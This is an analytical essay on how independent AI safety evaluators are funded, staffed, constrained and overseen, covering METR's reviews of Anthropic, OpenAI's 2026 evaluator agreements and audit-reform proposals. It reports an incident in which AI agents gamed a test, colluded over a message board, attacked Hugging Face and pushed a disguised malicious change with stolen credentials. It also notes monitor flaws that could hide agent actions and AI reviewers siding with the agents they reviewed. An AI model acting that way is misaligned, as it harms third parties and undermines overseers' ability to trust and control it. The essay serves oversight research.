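One of the evaluators who assessed Anthropic for METR in autumn 2026 was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Bak-Coleman drew attention to the disclosure. The assessment's checklist also recorded that no evaluator worked for Anthropic at the time, which was accurate because the evaluators' shared standard covered only current employment.

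The prospect of a job with a developer can give an individual evaluator a strong motive to stay silent, even when the evaluator's organisation has none. Suppose a job at Anthropic would pay $300,000 a year more than METR does, and publishing an unwelcome finding would cut the evaluator's chance of getting it from 60% to 40%. Publishing would then cost the evaluator an expected $60,000 in the first year, even though Anthropic had offered nothing in return for silence. METR itself would lose nothing.

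The pressure could be weaker in practice. Several people work on such an assessment, and they may notice if a colleague plays down a result. A safety team might also prefer to hire someone who finds faults. METR knew about the talks and told its readers, but the disclosure is not evidence that the evaluator softened anything.

Past jobs at developers are a more common link. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Miles Brundage, the first-named author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, led policy research at OpenAI before launching the auditing institute AVERI in January 2026, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

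Bak-Coleman gives two examples of people who later helped evaluate a company they had worked for. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and is credited in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed OpenAI and three other developers. Bak-Coleman notes that the report's checklist of conflicts does not mention Cunningham's earlier job. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risk that its models might manipulate people, and contributed to the system card for its model GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a report by the non-profit Transluce on how models, including GPT-4o, behave in conversations about mental health.

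Someone who has left a developer may have no income to lose by criticising it, unless they kept shares or hope to return. They may be fond of former colleagues, or reluctant to find fault with work they helped to produce. They may also have left because they disliked how the company was run. It is therefore hard to tell from a CV whether any bias would favour the developer or count against it.

Some departing employees have also signed promises not to criticise the company. Barnes signed one when she left OpenAI. She has written that she now thinks it is unlikely to be enforceable, and that she never imagined OpenAI could sue her for saying something true and reasonable.

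Evaluators also have friendships with developers' staff, which are harder to list than jobs. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of those employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) praises METR for its candour but argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed the rules for accountants. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would usually have a conflict of interest. Friends can't threaten to withhold a contract, so the likely effect of these ties is unconscious leniency.

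Evaluators could avoid many of these ties by refusing to hire anyone from a developer, but they are already short of people. Barnes told Business Insider that METR has struggled to recruit enough researchers despite the money it has raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. People who have built these systems also know where to look for faults. A ban would probably reduce bias but lead to more honest mistakes. Evaluators would lose less expertise if they only kept former employees off evaluations of their old company for a few years.

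The developer's own staff can also have jobs at stake. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. If so, even an evaluator with no ties to the developer might miss something that an employee would otherwise have mentioned.

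### Free use of the models

Testing a model takes a lot of computing, which developers normally charge for by the token, a small piece of text that the model reads or writes. METR accepts no money from developers but uses what it calls "significant free tokens" for its evaluations, research and engineering. METR's *Featured Research* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have provided tokens and access.

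A developer that disliked a report could stop supplying METR with tokens. The harm would depend on how much METR would have to pay for them, and METR does not put a value on the tokens. Donors could cover the cost. Epoch AI's list includes a $600,000 grant from Coefficient Giving in July 2026 for computing. A non-profit with $71m in new commitments could presumably buy a good deal of computing time.

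METR could not buy access to unreleased models or internal records, because only the developer can grant it. This access is probably the most valuable thing METR gets from developers, and losing it would end the kind of work METR is best known for. Refusing free tokens would therefore remove only the smaller part of METR's dependence on developers. No developer is publicly known to have threatened to withdraw METR's tokens over a finding.

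### When OpenAI paid for the test

A developer can also pay for the test that others use to judge its models. In November 2024 Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI had funded it, but Epoch did not disclose this publicly until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about a quarter of the problems. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying.

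Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted in January 2025 that this had been a mistake. He said Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding until around the time OpenAI announced o3. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions, though he said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on them.

Epoch stood to lose the funding, and would have broken its contract by speaking earlier. The late disclosure was still an omission, because readers of o3's score had good reason to want to know that OpenAI had paid for the problems and could see many of them. It does not show that Epoch adjusted a result. In April 2025, Epoch tested the public version of o3 and reported a score of around 10%, well below OpenAI's figure. The two tests used different versions of the model and different amounts of computing, so the gap does not prove that OpenAI's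 figure was false. But Epoch published a result that was awkward for a company that had paid it.

### Bak-Coleman's case against the non-profits

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that these ties, each of which might look minor by itself, add up to an industry that largely evaluates itself. He examined the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 organisations that had called for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". He writes that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, many of them linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the money and time available. The charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators.

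One of Bak-Coleman's examples is Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight. Hedley was previously a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, worked at a university research centre with effective-altruist funding, and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, which is also among METR's supporters. Another example is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member who was a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that a few members of the forum, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, are outside this network.

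Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if investors in BP and Shell funded charities that in turn funded the groups inspecting the oil industry. METR's own policy uses a similar test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman thinks many people would.

The evaluators' published policies address part of this. METR calls accurate and impartial assessments its highest priority and promises to disclose any conflict of interest it cannot remove. Apollo Research keeps people with a financial interest away from the relevant evaluation. Members of the project pointed Bak-Coleman to the forum's standard on independence, but he found serious gaps in it. These measures deal mainly with individual evaluators and contracts, whereas he objects to how the whole field gets its money and staff.

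Bak-Coleman also anticipates the reply that billionaires have given their shares to charity and that former employees have sold theirs. These donations and sales remove much of the personal gain, which matters under the honesty condition. They do less for public trust, because a foundation may still want its shares to rise to have more to give away. Bak-Coleman says that his argument is about the field's structure and public image as well as actual influence, and that he is not judging anyone's intentions.

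His argument about public trust is convincing. Readers who cannot check an evaluator's work have to rely on the evaluator's independence, and they may reasonably discount a report from someone who shares the developer's funders, even if the report is honest. The argument is less informative about how much the reports are distorted, because a map of connections cannot show how strongly any one of them affects a finding, and almost any competent evaluator in a field this small would appear on it.

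### What METR has published about Anthropic

METR's reports on Anthropic are a better test of whether the ties have made METR lenient. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about AI systems automating AI research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about its use of the models, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

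METR was critical again in November, finding that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL reports. It also thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that METR had "complete independence" to reach its conclusions and that many of them matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

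These reports are hard to reconcile with the claim that METR cannot risk displeasing Anthropic. The May review is the stronger evidence, because it criticised Anthropic's reasoning without suggesting that the company's technology was advancing unusually fast. But an evaluator can publish some criticism and still leave out more serious problems, and Anthropic had removed much of the most informative evidence from the November assessment before publication. It is also unclear whether an evaluator without METR's ties to Anthropic would have been harsher.

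Researchers could test this by giving the same transcripts and test results to several evaluators with different ties to developers, and telling only some of them which developer's model produced the material. If those who knew were consistently more lenient towards developers that funded them, supplied them or might hire them, the ties would be the likely cause. Nobody appears to have run this experiment with the organisations that now evaluate the leading developers.

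## Who decides what an outside evaluator may see and publish?

Even an evaluator with no ties to a developer sees only what the developer shows it. The developer usually chooses which questions the evaluator investigates and which records it sees, decides which employees may talk to it and how long it may stay, and removes confidential material from the report before publication. The developer also decides whether to invite the evaluator back. Any of these choices can make a report misleading even if every sentence in it is true.

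Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 1% of short tasks and in 20% of tasks that run overnight. If the developer shares only the records of short tasks, the evaluator will truthfully report a rate of 1%. An honest evaluator will add that it saw no overnight tasks, but many readers will remember only the 1%. The developer may not have planned this, and may have shared only those records because they were easier to copy.

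OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against blind spots as one reason for using outside assessors. But a developer doesn't know where its blind spots are, so a list of questions it draws up alone will probably miss them.

### Six days at OpenAI

The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 is the best-documented example of how these choices affect a report. OpenAI had been testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require breaking into software through a particular flaw. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents given one often looked for a way to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

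OpenAI invited two METR employees and a Redwood researcher to investigate misbehaviour by AI agents. The three describe their working conditions in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, mostly about what the agents did, why they did it and whether they hid it. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed for such inquiries, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and repairs worked.

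OpenAI also set the dates the inquiry covered, 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose the end date because of the last serious attack on Hugging Face, which makes sense for an inquiry into that attack. But the agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, thinks those later break-ins are probably more important for judging how serious the incident was, according to The Indian Express's *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI published its own 38-page report, which covers the whole two months in less depth. The outside team did not see that report before publication or check its claims.

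The researchers originally had two days, but OpenAI asked them back twice, for a total of six. They could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a sample is useful for reconstructing an attack but is a poor guide to what the typical agent was doing. For the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the earlier set, from agents that appeared to have used the main message board.

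Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers, said that the team's view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, according to the New York Times report that The Indian Express republished. Until the third visit, for instance, the researchers thought that "PHASEONE" meant a stage of one of the agents' projects. It was the name of an agent, usually one that had handed out hundreds of assignments to the others. If the inquiry had ended after two days as planned, its report could have been honest but wrong about who was organising the agents.

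OpenAI offered the third visit because the researchers had told the company in their second report that their data was incomplete. This suggests that an evaluator has some bargaining power if it can state the limits of its evidence, since a developer that wants a convincing report has a reason to fill the gaps.

The researchers also tested whether the new set of transcripts was complete by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Other evaluators could use the same method to check a developer's selection, although here OpenAI had also supplied the copy of the board.

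The team could not query the internal model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using that model too. The team could request data from OpenAI's systems but could not search for it themselves. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

### Using one of the suspects as an assistant

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The team therefore relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was also the model behind about 5% of the agents involved. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which were often hard to follow and did not always highlight what mattered.

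Wijk and colleagues list several mistakes the model made. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of whatever agent it was reading about. One such agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, under a harmless-sounding description. The first analysis agent to examine the case did not clearly say that this was deceptive. A second, asked to review the case, thought the first might have overstated the problem because other agents had approved the change.

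These errors look more like unintended leniency by AI monitors than a plan to protect other agents. The researchers noticed no lies but were not confident they would have caught one. Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, had no strong reason to expect sabotage from his AI assistants this time but thinks that will probably change, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

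The time limit made the problem worse. Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the model's errors, but that nobody could have done the work by hand in the time available. A developer that sets a short deadline for reviewing a huge set of records therefore also decides, perhaps unintentionally, how much of it a model will read.

### What the researchers could publish

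OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the broad scope and terms of the inquiry. The researchers' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased others and marked where they had done so. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it.

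OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the researchers changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response. They say in a footnote that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies. They were also aware that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate the next serious incident. They write that these concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

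This footnote is direct evidence that the prospect of future access can influence evaluators even when the developer makes no threat. Future access is part of V in the honesty condition, and the evaluators acknowledge that they had it in mind. Their motive was not purely selfish, since the public would also lose if developers stopped inviting investigators. That makes the pressure harder to resist, because an evaluator can soften a report and sincerely believe that doing so serves the public. Someone who wanted to deceive readers would be unlikely to have written the footnote, but readers can't tell from it which passages would otherwise have been more critical.

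Publication terms can differ greatly even between the same organisations in the same summer. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to test the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary, in October. OpenAI could redact the summary, and this time the evaluators had no independent right to disclose the redactions. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

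There is good reason to keep the details of such weaknesses secret, because an attacker or a misbehaving model could use them. That is not a reason to hide the fact that something was redacted. METR and Redwood said they expected more openness in future evaluations.

### The October dismissals

Evaluators also learn from a developer's employees, who can explain what the records mean and what is missing from them. The three employees OpenAI dismissed in early October, Balesni, Korbak and Jasmine Wang, all worked on safety. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the Hugging Face inquiry.

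Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, without giving details or putting anything in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that he believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). Balesni wrote that he was told in his exit call that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)).

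OpenAI says the three dismissed employees all broke its rules on sensitive information. It referred to a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything in the letter they had published, and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It has not said publicly what the three did. Companies often keep such matters private, and dismissed employees have an interest in presenting their own conduct well, so outsiders cannot tell who is right.

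Evaluators may lose sources whether OpenAI or the dismissed researchers are right. If OpenAI is right, employees who follow the rules are safe, but they don't know how the three researchers broke them, so cautious employees may avoid even permitted conversations. If the researchers are right, authorised contact with an evaluator can get people fired, which gives employees still more reason to keep quiet.

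Even a small risk of dismissal can discourage an employee from answering an evaluator's questions. Suppose an employee would lose $500,000 if dismissed and thinks that answering an awkward question carries a 2% chance of dismissal. Answering then has an expected cost of $10,000, and the employee gains only a clear conscience. The evaluator cannot distinguish an employee who is afraid to speak from one who has nothing to report. As a result, the evaluator's report may contain less information even if the company removes nothing from it.

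The two accounts call for different remedies. Clear rules would undo much of the damage if employees are merely unsure what they may say, but would achieve little if the company punishes people who obey them. In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, calls the clarity and quality of those rules a key early test. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Korbak and Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR about five weeks later.

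### The four agreements of 16 November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* summarises the four tasks, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms. "Alignment" in the table means whether a model does what its developer intends, and a "training run" is one continuous stretch of training.

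| Assessor | Task | Access | Duration | Audience and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would notice | Selected models, including unreleased ones; relevant training data, test results and monitoring records; staff chosen by OpenAI | Four months | The public; two reports, after redaction |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; a second test of its monitoring is provisionally agreed | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | No length reported | The public; findings after redaction |
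| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, safety documents and researchers approved in advance | No length reported | The public; findings after redaction |
| Goodfire | Study models' inner workings to monitor and debug training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | No length reported | Mainly OpenAI's researchers; some findings published |

METR can set its own priorities within the training run, so it can follow up on something unexpected. But its agreement with OpenAI limits the first phase to that run. In October, METR had proposed that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. As Mother Jones points out, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive" than that proposal.

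Goodfire's task differs from the others because it works largely for OpenAI itself. Helping a company's researchers debug their training is closer to consulting than to auditing, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. It is still useful, and Goodfire may find dangers that nobody else would. OpenAI said that the four agreements support its commitments under the White House accord, which calls for an independent external auditor or evaluator. Goodfire barely fits that description unless it publishes findings that help outsiders judge OpenAI.

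### Apollo's terms

Apollo has published the most about its agreement. Six of its staff will work at OpenAI and assess four claims:

- training did not reward models for subversion, which here means covertly working against the developer's intentions;
- demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it during use inside the company;
- the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

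One report will cover the first claim, and another will cover the rest. Each is to give Apollo's methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions Apollo could not assess.

OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo because sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it might be unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from what it publishes, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding looks bad.

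The rule forbids the most obvious abuse, but a fact can be both confidential and embarrassing. If Apollo found that OpenAI's reward system had encouraged a model to hide its mistakes, the best evidence would be details of the reward system, which OpenAI could reasonably call a trade secret. Apollo could still publish its conclusion and explain how the redaction affected it, but readers would have to trust Apollo about what the missing evidence contained.

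Apollo can publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an employee mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks. If Apollo finds the gap in the records, it can report it. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI, which can confirm the gap or refuse to. This procedure protects OpenAI from rumours and mistaken employees. It also makes OpenAI responsible for any false attestation it gives.

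Readers can take a refusal as a hint that OpenAI is hiding something damaging, but the hint is weaker if OpenAI also refuses many harmless requests. Suppose ten of 100 requests concern something damaging. If OpenAI refuses those ten and a fifth of the 90 harmless ones, 36% of its 28 refusals will hide something damaging. If it refuses four fifths of the harmless ones, the figure falls to 12%, barely above the 10% that a reader would have assumed anyway. A developer can therefore make its refusals almost meaningless by refusing often. It would help if Apollo published the number of requests as well as the refusals.

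Asking for an attestation may also reveal who talked. If only three people knew about the switched-off monitor, OpenAI could probably guess which one had told Apollo. After the October dismissals, employees may well think of this before they mention anything.

Apollo can speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This partly provides the clear rules that the dismissed researchers had asked for, but it rules out a private conversation, which a worried employee might prefer.

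### Is this "employee-like access"?

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". After his dismissal, Korbak wrote that this was "an awkward overpromise" which the company now wanted to abandon quietly. In his view, embedded auditing works only if auditors have an employee's access and are not hired for one specific job.

In the NPR report, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that the four assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees tell evaluators what they have missed. Slack messages could help similarly, because an evaluator who sees staff worrying about a problem knows to ask about it.

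Mother Jones adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of the assessors' teams, and argues that a truly independent investigation would not give the company so much control. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. Mowshowitz considers the assessors credible and their investigations valuable, and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to allow them. But he agrees that the agreements do not meet Altman's pledge.

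OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to specific safety claims. Apollo calls the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights of access and disclosure.

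AI companies also worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals, according to CNA. The worry is reasonable, especially since Anthropic has invested in one of OpenAI's assessors. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, responds that outsiders inspect nuclear and aviation systems, whose makers also have intellectual property to protect.

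A report with a narrow scope can still be honest. Six people with four months to examine four defined claims may well learn more about those claims than a larger team free to examine anything at the company. But readers, or OpenAI, might mistake a good result on one training run for approval of the whole company. An evaluator can guard against this by stating prominently what it did not examine, but it cannot control how the developer quotes the report.

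METR's broader access at Anthropic suggests that a company with secrets can still give evaluators more access than OpenAI has, but Anthropic also cut important evidence from METR's November assessment. Broad access helps an evaluator learn more, but the public benefits only from what the evaluator can report. Apollo has not said when its four months begin, and by early December none of the four assessors seems to have published a report under the new agreements.

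## Which rules would make honest reporting the better choice for an auditor?

Under the agreements of autumn 2026, a developer picks its own evaluators, decides much of what they see and can decline to invite them back. Most proposals for changing this would reduce what an auditor gains from a false clean report or increase what it expects to lose by issuing one. Several work badly on their own, and some that look strict would make lying more profitable.

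### Paying auditors from a common fund

Developers could pay for audits without choosing the auditors. If a third party collects the money and assigns the work, a clean report no longer makes a developer more likely to rehire the auditor, so the ΔV term in the honesty condition falls to about zero.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggest that AI companies pay around 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund. For the leading companies at the time, this would have been roughly $10m to $50m each, in the same range as the average audit fee of a large listed American company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and move them to another developer after a set period.

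Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to start the fund with its members' money. That would be quick because it needs no new law. But a company that disliked a report could stop contributing, and an administrator who feared losing $50m would have a reason to send that company a lenient assessor. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts, has a similar weakness. Meta paid $130m into an irrevocable trust for the board's first six years, but the board still relies on Meta to add money to the trust.

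*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses that example to argue for compulsory fees. American listed companies already have to pay for the board that oversees their auditors, and drug companies have paid fees towards the official review of their products since 1992.

In this scheme, one body decides which auditors qualify, and a separately governed fund administrator assigns and pays them. Auditors bid for each job with a written plan. The administrator compares prices only among competent bidders, and uses rotation or open competition when several qualify. A developer can object to an auditor that has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but cannot pick a replacement. The administrator pays auditors at agreed milestones, such as handing over the evidence. It never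 sees the findings, so it cannot favour auditors whose findings are convenient.

Kalkar and colleagues would pay auditors no more for finding many faults than for finding few. This removes the temptation to invent faults, but it also removes the reward for damaging evidence, a reward that Tirole's model relies on. An auditor on a flat fee may not look very hard, as Mookherjee and Png warned about inspectors on a fixed salary. To counter this, the scheme includes reviews of the quality of auditors' work, and the results affect which jobs they are assigned later. An auditor would then want to please the administrator instead of the developer, which helps only if the administrator can tell careful work from work that is merely quick and uncontroversial.

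The best evidence for assigning auditors comes from Gujarat, where the reform also included backchecks and, later, a bonus for accuracy. Nobody has tried such a fund for AI, and the shortage of evaluators would limit it at first. Kalkar and colleagues propose spending part of the money on training and on grants to newcomers, which might eventually ease the shortage. Some of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI and could receive money from one.

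A fund also leaves the side benefits (B) alone, including consulting work and future jobs at the developer.

### Licensing private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, has proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators. Dean Ball has argued for a version he compares to bank supervision, and a non-profit called Fathom has turned it into model legislation. The licensed bodies in most American bills are called independent verification organizations, or IVOs.

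AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains the reasoning behind these proposals. Legislators understand AI systems less well than the companies that build them, and fixed rules soon go out of date. Private verifiers work more closely with the technology, and competition should push them to keep their standards current.

A licence raises L, the loss from exposure, because an auditor that loses its licence loses every client at once. If exposure costs $5m, the firm that gains $1.5m from a false clean report stays honest only when the chance of exposure is at least 30%. If exposure would instead cost the firm its licence, and with it five clients worth $3m each, a 10% chance is enough.

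This works only if the state is willing to withdraw a licence. Connecticut's pilot scheme allows at most five IVOs, so disqualifying one could remove a fifth of the approved verifiers. The regulator might hesitate to do that over a single bad report, and the verifiers would know about that hesitation.

The essay's main objection is that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers. Competition would then reward verifiers for pleasing developers as well as for doing the job well, much as it did among New York's inspection garages. A state that tracked actual safety outcomes could correct this where harm is frequent and easy to trace. It would have much more trouble with rare catastrophes, because a careless verifier could go years without one.

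Some bills make the conflict worse by rewarding certified developers. According to AI Frontiers, California's SB 813 would have protected them from lawsuits over harm caused by their systems. This protection makes a clean report more valuable to the developer, which can then afford to offer more for it. It may also lower q, the chance of exposure, because lawsuits are one way false reports are discovered. Connecticut's law offers weaker protection, since certification helps a company in court but doesn't fully protect it.

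Protecting auditors from lawsuits can weaken their incentive to report honestly. Kalkar and colleagues report that a draft federal bill of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have made IVOs immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. There is a reasonable case for some protection, because good auditors may stay out of the market if they can be sued for honest mistakes. But broad immunity also protects careless or lenient auditors, and intent is hard to prove even against an auditor who lied.

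### Making insurers bear the risk

AI Frontiers instead proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a danger has to pay the resulting claims out of its own capital, so it loses money even if no regulator notices the mistake. Its incentives are closer to those of a bond investor, who wants an accurate rating, than to those of a car owner who wants a certificate.

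Insurers may also pay for safety measures that no single customer would fund. LawAI, a legal research institute, gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the neighbours. The owner ignores that benefit when deciding what to spend, but an insurer that covers most of the street takes it into account. An insurer that covered several AI developers might similarly pay for better tests or a shared record of accidents.

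Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that this market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. Insurers learned to price the risk without making customers reduce it. The paper is mainly about companies that use AI. Their insurers often cannot tell which models the companies run or whether the promised controls exist. The insurer of a large AI developer could demand access before issuing a policy, but it would probably need an evaluator to interpret what it saw.

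The insurer's incentives also weaken for the largest disasters. If a policy pays at most $500m, an accident that does $50bn of damage costs the insurer no more than one that does $500m. And if the chance of a claim is 1% a year, a manager who sets the premium too low will probably have changed jobs before anyone finds out. Koivula and Tlaie add that AI risks could be systemic and global, unlike the risks of car accidents, which an insurer can spread over many separate customers. They would also strengthen liability law so that developers and insurers expect to pay for the harm.

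An insurer that learns of a fault wants the developer to fix it, but may not want the audit report published, because people suing the developer could use it as evidence. The insurer could therefore receive an honest report while the public gets a vague one. A duty to pass serious findings to a regulator would partly solve this problem.

Some supporters of these ideas have a commercial interest in them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) lists a contact address for its author at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, but states that the company did not fund the research. Fortune (2026) lists the company and Fathom among the funders of AVERI, the auditing institute that Miles Brundage runs. Brundage told Fortune that large business customers could push developers into hiring auditors, and that insurers might do the same.

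### Checking the auditors' work

Backchecks, in which an oversight body re-examines audits, make dishonest reports more likely to be caught. Kalkar and colleagues want the body to check some audits at random, along with any that have serious consequences or attract credible complaints. The random checks keep every auditor at some risk, and the others focus effort where it is most likely to matter. An auditor whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the work at its own expense, and one with serious or repeated failings would get no new assignments until the body had reviewed its licence.

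The common fund would set aside money for repeating tests, and neither the developers nor the original auditor could veto its use. If each of these backchecks costs as much as the original audit, and one in five audits is checked, the total cost of auditing rises by about 20%.

Omissions are harder to catch than invented results, but a written plan can expose some of them. Under this proposal, an auditor records the question, the system version and the methods before testing begins, and must explain any later change. If the plan lists 12 tests and the report describes 11, a reviewer can ask about the missing one. The plan can't expose a test that the auditor decided to leave out of it from the start.

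Kalkar and colleagues also borrow an idea from forensic laboratories, where supervisors can slip test samples into ordinary casework without telling the analysts which they are. An AI overseer might give evaluators a model with a planted fault. If the final report did not mention the fault, the evaluator's working notes could show whether the staff had missed it or found it and left it out. It could be expensive to plant a fault that experienced evaluators would not recognise as a test.

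The current science of AI evaluation limits all such checks. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to ensure that results apply much beyond the exact settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, added that results vary more as evaluators move from a single model to a whole system and then to groups of agents. Honest evaluators are therefore most likely to disagree on the broad questions that matter most, so backchecks are least able to expose a dishonest evaluator on those questions.

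Kalkar and colleagues want separate research bodies to test auditing methods, and they want auditors to say when no reliable method exists for a question. Publishing the methods would let more people check the results, but developers could also use the details to prepare their models for the tests.

A second auditor may also share the first one's assumptions. Kalkar and colleagues cite the Center for Democracy and Technology's warning that evaluators and developers' staff often belong to the same social circles and think about AI risks in similar ways. A backcheck by someone from the same circle should still catch an invented result, but it is much less likely to catch a lenient reading of a transcript, because the second reader may be lenient in the same way.

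### Rules on conflicts of interest

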